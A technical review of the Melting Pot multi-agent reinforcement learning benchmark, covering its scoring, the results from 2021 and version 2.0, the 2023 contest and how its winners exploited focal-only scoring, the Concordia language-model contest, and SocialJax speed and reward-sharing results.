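The sum runs over all N players, and m is the number of focal players. The term cᵢ is 1 if player i belongs to the focal population and 0 if it belongs to the background population, and Rᵢ is the total reward of player i in an episode. The expected value E averages over the random choice of players from both populations and over chance events in the game. All rewards in an episode count equally, although the agents in the 2021 experiments learned with a discount factor of 0.99.

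In resident mode, focal players outnumber the strangers, and the scenario usually tests whether a group's way of cooperating survives a few newcomers. In visitor mode, strangers are the majority, and the focal players often have to recognise and follow the local customs. Some scenarios have equal numbers of both. The first version of Melting Pot also had a universalization mode, which had no strangers. It filled every place with copies of one agent from the focal population to test what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

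### A scenario in Clean Up

One of the 2021 scenarios for Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, has five focal players and two strangers. Each stranger cleans only while at least two other players are cleaning. If two focal players start cleaning, both strangers join them. One focal player can then return to the orchard, because each stranger still sees the other stranger and the second focal player cleaning. If the second one leaves too, each stranger sees only one other cleaner, and both stop. Two focal players would have to return to the river to start them again.

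Here is an invented result for an episode that goes well:

| Player | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Three focal players who only eat | 200 each |
| Focal player who cleans briefly, then eats | 150 |
| Focal player who keeps cleaning | 0 |
| Two strangers | 10 each |

The focal players earn 750 in total, so the focal per-capita return is 750/5 = 150. The strangers' rewards don't count; including them would give an average of 770/7 = 110 over all seven players. The score would also be 150 if the five focal players took turns at the river and earned 150 each. The score therefore doesn't measure how fairly the focal players share or how they treat the strangers.

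Results also depend on how Melting Pot picks the focal players. Suppose a population consists of two agents that always clean and five that always eat. In self-play, each agent fills one of the seven places, so there are always two cleaners. In the scenario, Melting Pot fills each of the five focal places by drawing at random from the whole population, with replacement. The chance of at least two cleaners is then only 44 per cent, and the chance of none is 19 per cent. This population always fails in universalization mode, where copies of one agent fill all seven places, because either no apples grow or nobody eats them.

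Leibo and colleagues chose independent draws to penalize a fixed division of labour. Agents can still divide the work, but they do best if they choose their roles during the episode in response to what the others are doing. This requirement makes sense for agents that will end up in unpredictable groups, but it undervalues a team that its owner would always deploy together.

### How to make a stranger

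The designers call the members of the background population bots, and they build them in three steps: specification, training and quality control.

A designer decides how a bot should behave, then looks for rewards that would teach it to do so. The designer can attach a reward or penalty to any event the substrate records, such as a player eating an apple or hitting another player. This makes the bot's task much easier than the focal agents' task, because focal agents learn only from pixels and the rewards of the actual game. For a later version of Commons Harvest, the designers made peaceful bots by penalizing them whenever they fired the beam. They made aggressive bots by giving them the normal rewards but training them alongside other bots that got extra rewards for firing.

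Some behaviour is too complicated to train with a single reward. For these cases, the designers train a neural network to pursue several simple goals, switching between them at random times during training. A short hand-written program then selects which goal the network pursues at any moment. The designers call these bots puppets, and they include the Clean Up bots that help only when others help.

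Good partner bots were harder to train for Partnership, a version of Commons Harvest in which apples grow in rooms with two entrances. Two players must each guard one entrance and trust the other not to take too many apples. The designers knew that the learning agents of the time rarely developed such trust, so they put a line of invisible tiles down the middle of each room and penalized bots for crossing it. The bots learned to stay on their own side, where each guarded its entrance and picked apples. They behaved like trustworthy partners without having learned anything about trust.

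The designers also have to prepare the bots for unfamiliar agents, so they include some training partners that are likely to behave like the agents under test. In a game based on rock-paper-scissors, for instance, bots that specialise in one of the three choices train alongside agents that follow the game's ordinary rewards. Finally, the designers run 10 to 30 episodes with each candidate bot and reject those that don't behave as intended.

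This method produces many tests with little effort, but the strangers show only behaviour that somebody thought of and managed to train. A good score shows that agents can deal with these particular strangers, which may have little in common with human drivers or a competitor's software.

### The 2021 experiment

The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, for 2 to 16 players. The substrates ranged from purely competitive games to kitchens in which all players want the same thing, with social dilemmas in between. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms. A3C was an established general-purpose method, V-MPO was a newer one that had done very well in single-agent tests, and OPRE was designed for games with several agents. Each had a selfish variant, which learned from its own reward, and a prosocial variant, which learned from the group's average reward. The researchers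 used only the selfish variants in the purely competitive games, because the average reward in those games is always zero.

For each algorithm and substrate, the researchers trained one group of agents for a billion steps per agent. Because a return of 50 may be excellent in one game and poor in another, they rescaled the returns in each scenario so that the worst agent scored 0 and the best scored 1. They also included two agents as reference points. One acted at random. The other, called the exploiter, was an A3C agent that trained directly on the test scenario for up to a billion steps, learning from its own reward. The researchers expected the random agent to score worst and the exploiter to score best.

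V-MPO had the highest average score, followed by OPRE and A3C. Its lead came from competitive games, and the three performed about equally well where interests were mixed. The choice of reward made a larger difference in the social dilemmas, as the returns in Clean Up show:

| Situation | A3C selfish | A3C prosocial | OPRE selfish | OPRE prosocial | V-MPO selfish | V-MPO prosocial | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
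| Self-play | 0.0 | 36.9 | 0.0 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 188.6 | – |
| 3 focal players, 4 bots that mostly clean | 91.5 | 380.3 | 330.6 | 290.7 | 280.5 | 354.5 | 722.6 |
| 4 focal players, 3 bots that never clean | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 18.7 | 0.0 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| 5 focal players, 2 bots that clean if two others do | 53.5 | 194.4 | 134.4 | 150.6 | 81.8 | 271.7 | 256.1 |
| Seven copies of one agent | 0.0 | 20.9 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.9 | 13.5 | – |

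In self-play on Clean Up, groups of selfish agents grew almost no apples. A selfish agent gets no reward for cleaning, while a prosocial agent gets a seventh of the reward for every apple that any of the seven players eats. Leibo and colleagues conclude that only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random in this game.

The returns with strangers are harder to interpret. In the scenario with five focal players and two bots, random agents earned 42.0 and selfish OPRE agents 134.4. Those OPRE agents had earned nothing in self-play, so the bots probably did most of the cleaning, even though they were supposed to wait until two others cleaned. Either the bots cleaned more readily than described, or the OPRE agents sometimes cleaned when strangers were around. Each algorithm was also trained only once, so it is hard to know how much of any difference is due to luck.

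In the last row, which shows the effect on a division of labour, prosocial V-MPO's score fell from 188.6 in self-play to 13.5 with seven copies of a single agent. OPRE's score fell even more sharply, from 237.9 to 1.5, in a game about keeping two chemical cycles running, where some of its agents had specialised and relied on others to do the rest.

### Why prosocial agents usually scored worse

Prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones over the whole benchmark. Leibo and colleagues give two reasons. First, a shared reward hides the effect of an agent's actions, as Xu and colleagues also describe, so an agent may learn to do nothing while the others earn rewards for it. Second, prosocial agents meet only cooperators during training, so they never learn to protect themselves.

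Commons Harvest fits the second explanation. In the open version, prosocial groups earned between 51 and 66 per player in self-play, while selfish groups earned only about 16. When six of the sixteen players were bots that fired often and harvested too much, the prosocial agents earned between 5 and 14, while the selfish ones still earned about 16. In a version with rooms that one player can defend, selfish agents did better even in self-play, earning 50.6 to 99.4 while prosocial agents earned 16.8 to 27.6. An agent that can keep others out has a selfish reason to preserve its apples, as Perolat and colleagues had already found.

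But exploitation can't explain all the losses. In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, eight players collect green tokens for "cooperate" and red ones for "defect". When one player hits another with a beam, each gets a payoff that depends on the tokens both carry. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, a player with three green tokens and one red gets 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 against a pure defector, who gets 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25. The player with the lower payoff then leaves the game for 200 steps.

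Prosocial A3C agents earned 20.0 in self-play here, but only 5.7 when they visited seven bots that almost always cooperated, even though nobody was exploiting them. The rule for ties is one possible cause. When two cooperators meet, both get 3, but the player who fired stays in the game and the other has to leave. Agents trained only on the average reward gain nothing by firing first, so they may spend much of a visit waiting to return.

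Selfish A3C agents earned 30.9 among the same cooperative bots. The designers describe exploiting the bots as the rational aim in this scenario, and the exploiter reached 55.7. A high focal per-capita return can therefore reflect good cooperation in one scenario and successful exploitation in another, and the average over all scenarios mixes the two.

The main score also ignores any benefit to the bots, which is partly why prosocial agents look worse on it. Leibo and colleagues measured this benefit separately, in the scenarios with at least as many bots as focal players. On average, the bots earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. The main exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents had learned too little to be useful partners. Prosocial agents usually didn't make the bots' incomes less equal, though they did slightly in Chicken, because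 not every bot could find a prosocial player to exploit.

### When the exploiter fails

The exploiters were supposed to show the best possible return. They did so in Clean Up when four bots kept the river clean and the focal players only had to eat. The exploiters earned 722.6 in that scenario, about twice as much as any other agent, but they earned nothing when the bots never cleaned.

A scenario with four focal players and three free riders still contains a social dilemma among the four, since each would rather another focal player did the cleaning. Exploiters train on the scenario itself, but that doesn't help if each follows only its own reward. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters who share their rewards might set a better upper limit. In some competitive games, exploiters failed instead because their opponents were so strong from the start that the exploiters never learned to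 beat them, while agents in self-play faced opponents who improved at the same pace.

A perfect rescaled score therefore means only that no other agent in the comparison did better in that scenario. In the scenario with five focal players and two bots, the best return was 271.7, from prosocial V-MPO, and the worst was 42.0, from the random agent. Selfish OPRE therefore scores (134.4 − 42.0)/(271.7 − 42.0) = 0.40, and the exploiter scores 0.93. In open Commons Harvest with six destructive bots, selfish A3C scores a perfect 1 with a return of 16.7, even though random agents earned 30.0 per player when they had that orchard to themselves.

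Raw returns can also mislead. In one cooking scenario, a single focal player joins three skilled bots, and everyone benefits from the meals. Random agents earned 247.8 there, close to the best trained agents at 252.7, because the bots produced almost all of the return. No trained group managed to serve a meal on its own.

### Version 2.0

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the benchmark to over 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. It also added roles, so that players in the same game can have different observations, actions or tastes. Researchers now train agents for each role without knowing which combination of roles the test will use. In one game, players plant and eat berries, which ripen fastest if everyone plants the same colour. By default, half the players prefer red and half prefer green. One scenario puts four players who prefer red among twelve bots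 that plant green. The visitors do best if they accept green, since four players can't change the colour of the whole field. The new protocol includes resident and visitor scenarios but no longer tests universalization.

Some of the old scenarios changed too. In Clean Up with five focal players and two bots, the bots now wait until three others are cleaning. For the invented population of two cleaners and five eaters, the chance of drawing enough cleaners therefore falls from 44 to 14 per cent, so scores for this scenario cannot be compared between the two versions.

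Agapiou and colleagues retested the same three algorithms, this time with three training runs each. They renamed their version of A3C to ACB because it had changed considerably since its invention. On average, ACB now came first, V-MPO second and OPRE third, whereas A3C had come last in 2021. The researchers think the main cause of the change was PopArt, a component that adjusts for the very different sizes of rewards across games. Only V-MPO had it in 2021, but all three algorithms had it in the retest. If they are right, the 2021 ranking reflected this component more than the algorithms themselves. They also warn against treating their own results as definitive, since they did not tune each algorithm carefully.

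Prosocial agents again did worse overall but were the only ones to do significantly better than random in Clean Up, as before. They also did best in several other dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and open Commons Harvest. Agapiou and colleagues infer that, to do well across all the tests, an agent would need to balance self-interest and prosociality according to the circumstances.

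The problems with rescaling remained. Agapiou and colleagues list scenarios from seven groups of games in which the original exploiter did no better than a random agent, including the Clean Up scenario with free riders. The game Coins has the opposite problem, because random agents do so badly that all other agents look good. Two players collect coins, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of that player's colour. If the random agent earns −300 and the best agent 10, two agents that constantly steal from each other and end up at 0 would score 0.97. The researchers watched the agents play and saw that none of the tested algorithms had learned to cooperate in Coins.

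Agapiou and colleagues attribute the low cooking scores to how hard it is to discover a whole recipe without rewards for intermediate steps. Other researchers usually give agents small extra rewards for steps such as putting an ingredient in a pot, but Agapiou and colleagues left these out to treat all substrates alike.

These baselines are now mainly of historical interest. They come from learning algorithms published between 2016 and 2020, using small neural networks with two layers for processing images and a memory of 128 units. They show how such agents failed among strangers, but they don't set a limit on what newer agents can do.

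### Scores from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers often use Melting Pot's worlds with different tests, so their scores don't extend the old tables. The closest to the original purpose is *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025). Their method, MRDG, trains a single agent to adapt to unfamiliar teammates and opponents. The agent stores examples of how other players behaved, looks up those that resemble its current company, and uses them to adjust the settings of its own neural network during play. Wang and colleagues compared it with three earlier methods on six Melting Pot games, with 500 million frames of training and four runs per method. These are the average rewards in the four social dilemmas, with standard deviations:

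| Method | Clean Up | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRDG | 233 ± 29 | 12.3 ± 0.6 | 34 ± 7 | 14.6 ± 1.3 |
| RPM | 152 ± 43 | 9.8 ± 1.4 | 27 ± 5 | 13.7 ± 2.2 |
| CSP | 87 ± 55 | 6.1 ± 0.8 | 26 ± 3 | 2.6 ± 4.3 |
| ODITS | 18 ± 31 | 5.6 ± 2.1 | 20 ± 8 | 2.4 ± 0.5 |

MRDG also came first in the two coordination games. Its lead over RPM, which trains agents with stored policies of varying skill, is clear in Clean Up but small in the Stag Hunt. When Wang and colleagues removed the part that adjusts the network during play, the reward fell from 14.6 to 7.0 in the Stag Hunt and from 12.3 to 6.7 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This suggests adapting to the other players matters a lot in both games.

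The score of 233 in Clean Up is hard to compare with the older results, because in 2021 prosocial V-MPO earned from 28.4 to 354.5 with strangers, depending on the scenario. Wang and colleagues also describe their training in two ways. In the main text, they report training on all six games and testing on one scenario from each, but in the appendix they report training on five and keeping the sixth for the test, which would make the game unfamiliar as well as the players. The comparison between the four methods may still be fair, but it doesn't show whether MRDG would beat the older baselines.

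Other researchers choose a few games to suit their question. For one paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), researchers chose the three environments where the results of earlier algorithms had varied least and the one where they had varied most. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses Melting Pot 2.4.0 for a method that gives game characters distinct personalities. It tests whether an observer can identify a character's personality from its movements, which focal per-capita return does not measure.

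Researchers have also tested language models in these environments. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) first had a small model with 4 billion parameters play Clean Up by choosing individual moves from a text description. It fired the cleaning beam in 95.8 per cent of 5,250 decisions and did nothing in the rest, so it never turned to face the dirt. Further training on individual moves only raised the share to 98.4 per cent.

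Mao and Perrault then let the model choose from larger steps, such as "clean dirt" or "eat apple", while ordinary code worked out the moves. They trained the agents on a shared team reward and gave each agent a small set of separate weights so that it could specialise. In Clean Up, some became cleaners and others eaters. Melting Pot's random draws would penalise this kind of fixed division of labour. The shared reward also removed the conflict of interest that makes Clean Up a dilemma.

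They also examined behaviour separately from reward. In Commons Harvest, the agents learned to preserve many more patches of apples, although their reward hardly changed. In one cooking game, the reward was high, but one agent did all the work while its partner stood idle. Focal per-capita return averages rewards, so it could fail to reflect either behaviour.

The 2023 Melting Pot contest linked its scores more directly to the old baselines. According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), the scores are focal per-capita returns, rescaled so that the worst version 2.0 baseline on each substrate gets 0 and the best gets 1. Scores can fall below 0 or above 1.

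## The 2023 Melting Pot contest: how the winners scored

Melting Pot's designers trained the first baselines themselves and had no reason to look for ways around their own scoring. Outsiders gained a reason in 2023, when a public contest offered a $10,000 prize pool for the highest scores. Over 600 people took part, in more than 100 teams. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Melting Pot Contest*, and these are at least as informative about the benchmark as about the agents.

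The organisers define cooperative intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and many kinds of partner. They define social welfare as the sum of all players' rewards, including those of the strangers. But they ranked the teams by focal per-capita return, which counts only the rewards of the agents under test. They tried to align the two measures by choosing scenarios in which an agent can reach its goals while also raising social welfare, but this doesn't guarantee that cooperation earns the highest score.

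### Four games and three phases

Each team had to submit agents for four substrates. Three appeared earlier in this report: Clean Up (7 players), Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix (8 players) and Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-planting game (16 players). In the fourth, Territory: Rooms, 9 players start in separate rooms and earn rewards by claiming walls with a beam. A second beam breaks walls and permanently removes other players.

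| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | 51 held-out, including those 12 | 80 | 23 | 8 |

In the development phase, teams had the background players' code and could use it for any purpose, including training. In the ten-day practice phase, they saw only their scores on 12 held-out scenarios but could still adjust their agents. For the final, each team picked up to three of its earlier submissions, and its best one counted.

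The final test was therefore only partly new to the teams. They had already tuned their agents to scores from nearly a quarter of its 51 scenarios, and the organisers had built the rest in a similar way to the public ones.

The scoring also let a team do well overall despite doing badly in some games. For example, a hypothetical team that scored 2.4, 1.4, 0.5 and 0.5 in the four games would average 1.2 and count as better than the best baseline, which scores 1, although it was worse in half the games. The top two teams did excel in a few games and do very badly in others.

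Chance doesn't explain the ranking. The leading teams' confidence intervals hardly overlapped, and the order stayed the same when the organisers discarded the best and worst quarters of the results, though the teams' scores were then much closer.

### The winning code

The winners, Team Marlshmallows, didn't train anything. They wrote a separate policy by hand for each game, watched how it did and adjusted it.

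Their Territory policy relies on a secret handshake. All focal players run the same code, so they can recognise each other by any unusual routine. Each one begins the episode by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence, and treats any neighbour that doesn't do the same as a stranger. Players that first meet later in the game greet each other with the claiming beam. There are only eight others to greet, so any player that fires it more than eight times must also be a stranger.

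The focal players then attack any strangers they can reach, staying out of the line of fire and retreating while their own beam recharges. From step 70 they also break through walls to take land that is unclaimed or belongs to strangers.

In Clean Up, the focal players first line up along the western wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others in the line only harvest. One cleaner leaves for the orchard once it has seen at least two other players in the water within the past 20 steps, and the other leaves once it has seen three. Each also leaves if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, and returns when it has seen no apples for three steps.

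The line-up avoids Melting Pot's penalty on a fixed division of labour by reassigning roles in each episode, which is roughly what the designers wanted agents to learn.

The policy for the Prisoner's Dilemma is much cruder. A focal player looks for red tokens, which stand for defection, and takes green ones only if it sees no red. Once it has two of either colour, it confronts the nearest available player, whether or not that player is also focal. The winning entry came last in this game among the eight entries the organisers profiled.

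Other teams also tried to tell teammates from strangers. Team monkey_king, which also wrote its rules by hand, had its Clean Up players form a line and choose roles based on how many teammates they counted. Team rookie used learning agents but added handwritten strategies. In one, focal players in Allelopathic Harvest were meant to turn themselves blue, an unpopular colour, to recognise each other. The team did poorly in that game because it had confused the codes for red and blue and noticed only on the last day.

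MeltingTeam thought the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma would be to cooperate with its own side and defect against everyone else. Its agents couldn't easily use the images to tell who was on their side, so the team trained them to cooperate with everyone.

### What happened to the strangers

Trivedi and colleagues also measured the rewards of the background players. Teams with high focal returns often left these players with low returns, and the problem was worst with hand-written policies.

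The clearest case comes from a Territory episode in which two focal players and a single stranger were close together. The focal players removed the stranger, then divided the land between them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the three would have earned 100 points if left in peace. If the fighting destroys walls worth 20 points and the two attackers capture the rest, they get 140 each. Focal per-capita return rises from 100 to 140, while social welfare falls from 300 to 280. This counts as a 40 per cent improvement on the leaderboard, even though it is a failure to cooperate by the organisers' own definition.

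A Clean Up case is harder to judge. The strangers start cleaning the river once a focal player does. The focal players line up to identify each other, one cleans just long enough to set the strangers to work, and from then on the focal players only eat. They take advantage of the strangers' willingness to help, but the river gets cleaned, and Trivedi and colleagues don't consider the result necessarily antisocial.

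The organisers drew three lessons:

1. Hand-written policies overfitted to focal return more than learned ones did. The organisers had assumed that reinforcement learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players, and they hadn't planned for entrants who would write code to do so.
2. Ranking teams on each substrate separately would have kept them from winning on the strength of a few games. The final scenarios should also have differed more from the public ones.
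3. Scoring the entries on several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial strategies.

The first lesson may give learning agents too much credit. MeltingTeam wanted to treat strangers differently but gave up because this was hard to do from pixels. Another learning-based entry, Tess-v1, gave its Territory agents a training reward of 1 for removing a player and only 0.75 for capturing a wall. A stronger learning algorithm might well have discovered something like the winners' handshake, since the scoring would have rewarded it. The third lesson addresses the actual cause, because it would change what the contest rewards.

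### Working back from scores to abilities

The organisers labelled each of the 51 final scenarios with up to 16 demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. *Beyond the high score*, by Marko Tešić and four colleagues, all of whom also worked on the contest report, uses these labels to estimate each entry's social abilities. Its method, called a measurement layout, is a statistical model that infers abilities from the pattern of an entry's successes and failures. If an entry does well in most scenarios but badly in those that require reciprocity, the model gives it a low estimate for that ability.

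They first cut the 16 demands to seven. Some labels were redundant because they always occurred together. Others were associated with higher scores, which makes little sense for demands that are supposed to make a scenario harder. The remaining seven were reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, convention following, time pressure, being a visitor, and behaving prosocially towards newcomers.

Each entry then gets seven abilities, θ₁ to θ₇, and a base chance ρ, all between 0 and 1. The predicted score in scenario i is a product of seven factors:

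Λᵢ = λᵢ₁ × λᵢ₂ × … × λᵢ₇

The factor λᵢⱼ equals θⱼ if the scenario makes demand j, and ρ if it doesn't. Because the factors multiply, a weakness in any ability that a scenario demands lowers the predicted score. Actual scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, vary around this prediction. The researchers fitted the model separately to each entry, using Bayesian inference to find the values of θ and ρ that are plausible given its scores.

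The table applies the formula to the published estimates for the winning entry and for one from Team 5, which scored lower.

| Demand in the scenario | Winner: estimate | Winner: predicted score | Team 5: estimate | Team 5: predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ρ = 0.84 | 0.29 | ρ = 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Being a visitor | θ = 0.97 | 0.33 | θ = 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Convention following | θ = 0.57 | 0.20 | θ = 0.68 | 0.18 |
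| Reciprocity | θ = 0.42 | 0.14 | θ = 0.71 | 0.19 |

The winner is well ahead where the scenario makes no social demand, and further ahead as a visitor. It falls behind once the scenario calls for reciprocity. (The paper describes ρ as the probability of success when there are no demands, but with seven factors the formula gives ρ⁷ in that case, which is why a base chance of 0.84 leads to a prediction of only 0.29.)

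Among the other entries, too, the higher-scoring ones had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocating, following conventions and dealing with newcomers. Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading teams, including some that used learning, may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't require prosocial ability.

The reliability of these profiles depends partly on how well the model predicts scores. For most entries, it did better than guessing the entry's average score. More flexible machine-learning models predicted slightly better, but they don't produce ability profiles. No method predicted well for several entries, so the researchers interpreted a profile only when the model behind it explained more than a quarter of the variation in the entry's scores.

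Even this was a fairly easy test. The researchers averaged each entry's scores over blocks of five episodes and set aside a fifth of the blocks for testing. If they drew these blocks at random, nearly every scenario in the test also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether the model could predict scores in a new scenario.

The high base chances also call for caution. Most demands are absent from most scenarios, so most of the factors in most predictions are ρ, and almost any entry with a high average will get a high base chance. As the researchers acknowledge, the high values may reflect general skill at the games. The model also leaves out the substrates, so if many of the scenarios labelled "reciprocity" come from one game, a low reciprocity ability could simply mean that the entry is bad at that game. This is a real possibility, because the winner's policy for the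 Prisoner's Dilemma was crude.

The profiles are therefore suggestive evidence that the winners didn't owe their scores to general cooperativeness. The winners' code and the strangers' low returns are stronger evidence.

### Did the contest show progress?

Trivedi and colleagues call the contest a success that pushed multi-agent reinforcement learning towards "more cooperatively intelligent agents". As evidence, they cite several entries that beat the established baselines. They also say the success of the deep learning entries shows significant progress on cooperating with unfamiliar partners.

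The best entry used no reinforcement learning, so it can't support the claim about reinforcement learning. Some of the eight teams that beat the baseline did use it, but they relied mainly on established algorithms and added knowledge of each game by hand. MeltingTeam, for instance, rewarded its agents for planting red berries, so they didn't have to learn to agree on a colour. It also gave them extra rewards for cleaning in Clean Up. The baselines had no such help and weren't carefully tuned, so beating them shows that knowing the game helps, which is useful to an engineer but isn't an advance in learning to cooperate.

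The comparison with the baselines is also based on focal return. The organisers define progress as higher rewards for the agents together with higher social welfare, but the Territory case shows that rewards can rise while social welfare falls. The report acknowledges that several high-performing agents did well on only a few of the desired abilities, sometimes at the expense of prosocial behaviour, and it calls Melting Pot an unsolved problem.

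### The successor contest on Concordia

Many of the same organisers ran a contest for language models in 2024. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* announcement uses the same definition of cooperative intelligence, but the test takes place in Concordia, a framework that works like a tabletop role-playing game. Agents describe in words what they want to do, and a program called the game master decides what happens.

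Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe five substrates. In one, workers decide whether to join a strike. In another, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. In the other three, friends choose a pub, merchants haggle over fruit, and reality show contestants play classic games such as the Stag Hunt.

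Every entry had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Participants submitted only the code around it, which could, for example, give the agent a memory or do calculations. This kept teams with bigger budgets from winning by using a better model.

The new design also addresses some of the problems with the 2023 contest. An agent is supposed to do well only if it finds opportunities for mutual gain, whereas the Melting Pot organisers had required only that such opportunities exist. The new score depends on what proportion of the group, including strangers, cooperates. The final test included some uncooperative strangers to check whether agents could avoid being exploited. Scores run from the lowest to the highest value theoretically possible in each scenario, so they don't depend on the strength of a baseline.

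The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents for the final evaluation on 14 held-out scenarios. The average score was 0.426 out of 1. The organisers ranked the agents with Elo ratings, as in chess, and then tested the top five or six against one another (the paper gives both numbers). The top three agents were the same under several other ranking methods.

Only five agents beat the organisers' baseline, a preset "rational agent", by a statistically significant margin. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* results page, from March 2025, reports 15 submissions above the highest baseline, apparently whether or not the difference was significant.

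The organisers again labelled the scenarios by the abilities they required, this time before the contest began. Requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points per ability. In a new set of measurement layouts, the top agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, while the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

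Several participants told the organisers that their agents had scored much higher in the development phase than in the final, so Smith and colleagues warn that the low scores may partly reflect overfitting to the public scenarios. The language model also sometimes failed to produce a meaningful answer. Since every agent ran on the same small model from 2024, the results show how well that model could perform with different code, but they are weak evidence of how well a current model would cooperate.

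## SocialJax and OpenSocialJax: faster simulation and language-model agents

The winners of the 2023 Melting Pot contest did no training, which also spared them a lot of computation. Melting Pot runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), and Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, estimate that training agents in it takes over 1,000 CPUs or a very long time. They also note that the code for the agents behind the official baselines isn't public. Among the alternatives, one open-source package offered only Clean Up and Harvest, and general libraries for multi-agent learning included a handful of social dilemmas with no standard way to compare agents.

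### Nine games on a graphics processor

SocialJax is a set of nine games, mostly from Melting Pot, rewritten in JAX, a Google library for numerical computing in Python. JAX translates calculations on arrays of numbers into instructions for a graphics processor (GPU), which can perform the same operation on many numbers at once. One GPU can therefore run thousands of copies of a game at the same time, along with the learning algorithm. Agents see a grid of 11 by 11 squares, with a number for each kind of object. In Melting Pot, agents see an area of the same size, but as an image of 88 by 88 pixels.

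Six of the nine games are Clean Up, Coins, a Prisoner's Dilemma with tokens, and three versions of Commons Harvest (an open map, rooms with one entrance, and rooms with two). The other three work as follows:

- In Coop Mining, a player can mine iron alone for 1 point. Gold pays 8 points to each miner, but only if two to four players mine it within three steps of one another.
- In Mushrooms, a red mushroom pays 1 point to the player who eats it. A blue one pays 3 points, which the other players share, and the eater gets nothing.
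- In Gift Refinement, a token triples when a player gives it away, and it can do so twice. Two players who trust each other can turn 1 point into 9, but the first recipient may simply cash in the 3.

Guo and colleagues measured speed with players that act at random, on a computer with one GPU and 14 CPU cores. These are the steps per second:

| Game | One original copy | One SocialJax copy | 128 copies | 4,096 copies |
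|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12,000 | 2,000 | 260,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Commons Harvest | 3,700 | 1,200 | 110,000 | 790,000 |
| Clean Up | 2,700 | 1,100 | 100,000 | 610,000 |

A single SocialJax copy is slower than the original, so the gain comes entirely from running many copies at once. With 4,096 copies, Clean Up runs about 226 times as fast as one original copy. This comparison favors SocialJax, because the same computer could have run an original copy on each of its 14 cores. If all 14 ran at full speed, the advantage would shrink to about 16 times.

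The difference in training time is larger. A billion steps of training, the amount each agent had in the 2021 Melting Pot experiment, take less than 3 hours for Coins in SocialJax. Guo and colleagues estimate that Melting Pot would take about 150 hours with one public training library and 1,300 with another. For Clean Up, they report a speed-up of 50 to 140 times. They extrapolated the times for the slower versions from shorter runs. The SocialJax agents also process much simpler observations, so some of the speed-up would remain even without a GPU.

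### How much reward to share

Most of the SocialJax algorithms are variants of PPO, a standard method that improves a policy in small steps. In the independent variant, each agent learns from its own observations and either its own reward or a common reward, usually the group's total. MAPPO and VDN use information about the whole group during training. Social value orientation penalises an agent when the ratio between the others' rewards and its own differs from a target.

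Reward exchange covers the range between selfish and common rewards. Agent i learns from

Uᵢ = s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ rⱼ,

where s is the share of its own reward that it keeps, n is the number of players, and the sum runs over the others. The exchange ratio is the value to an agent of another player's apple, relative to one of its own. With seven players and a ratio of 0.5, each agent keeps a quarter of its reward and passes an eighth to each of the other six. The table gives the average returns:

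| Game | Selfish (0) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Common (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest: one entrance | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest: two entrances | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
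| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

Selfish agents did worst in every game. But a common reward wasn't always best, and in Clean Up it earned the group only about half as much reward as a ratio of 0.5. Guo and colleagues explain this much as Leibo and colleagues explained the weak scores of prosocial agents in Melting Pot: a shared reward hides the effect of each agent's own actions and rewards idle agents. In Gift Refinement, however, any reduction in sharing greatly reduced the group's reward. The Clean Up results varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 340 at the best ratio.

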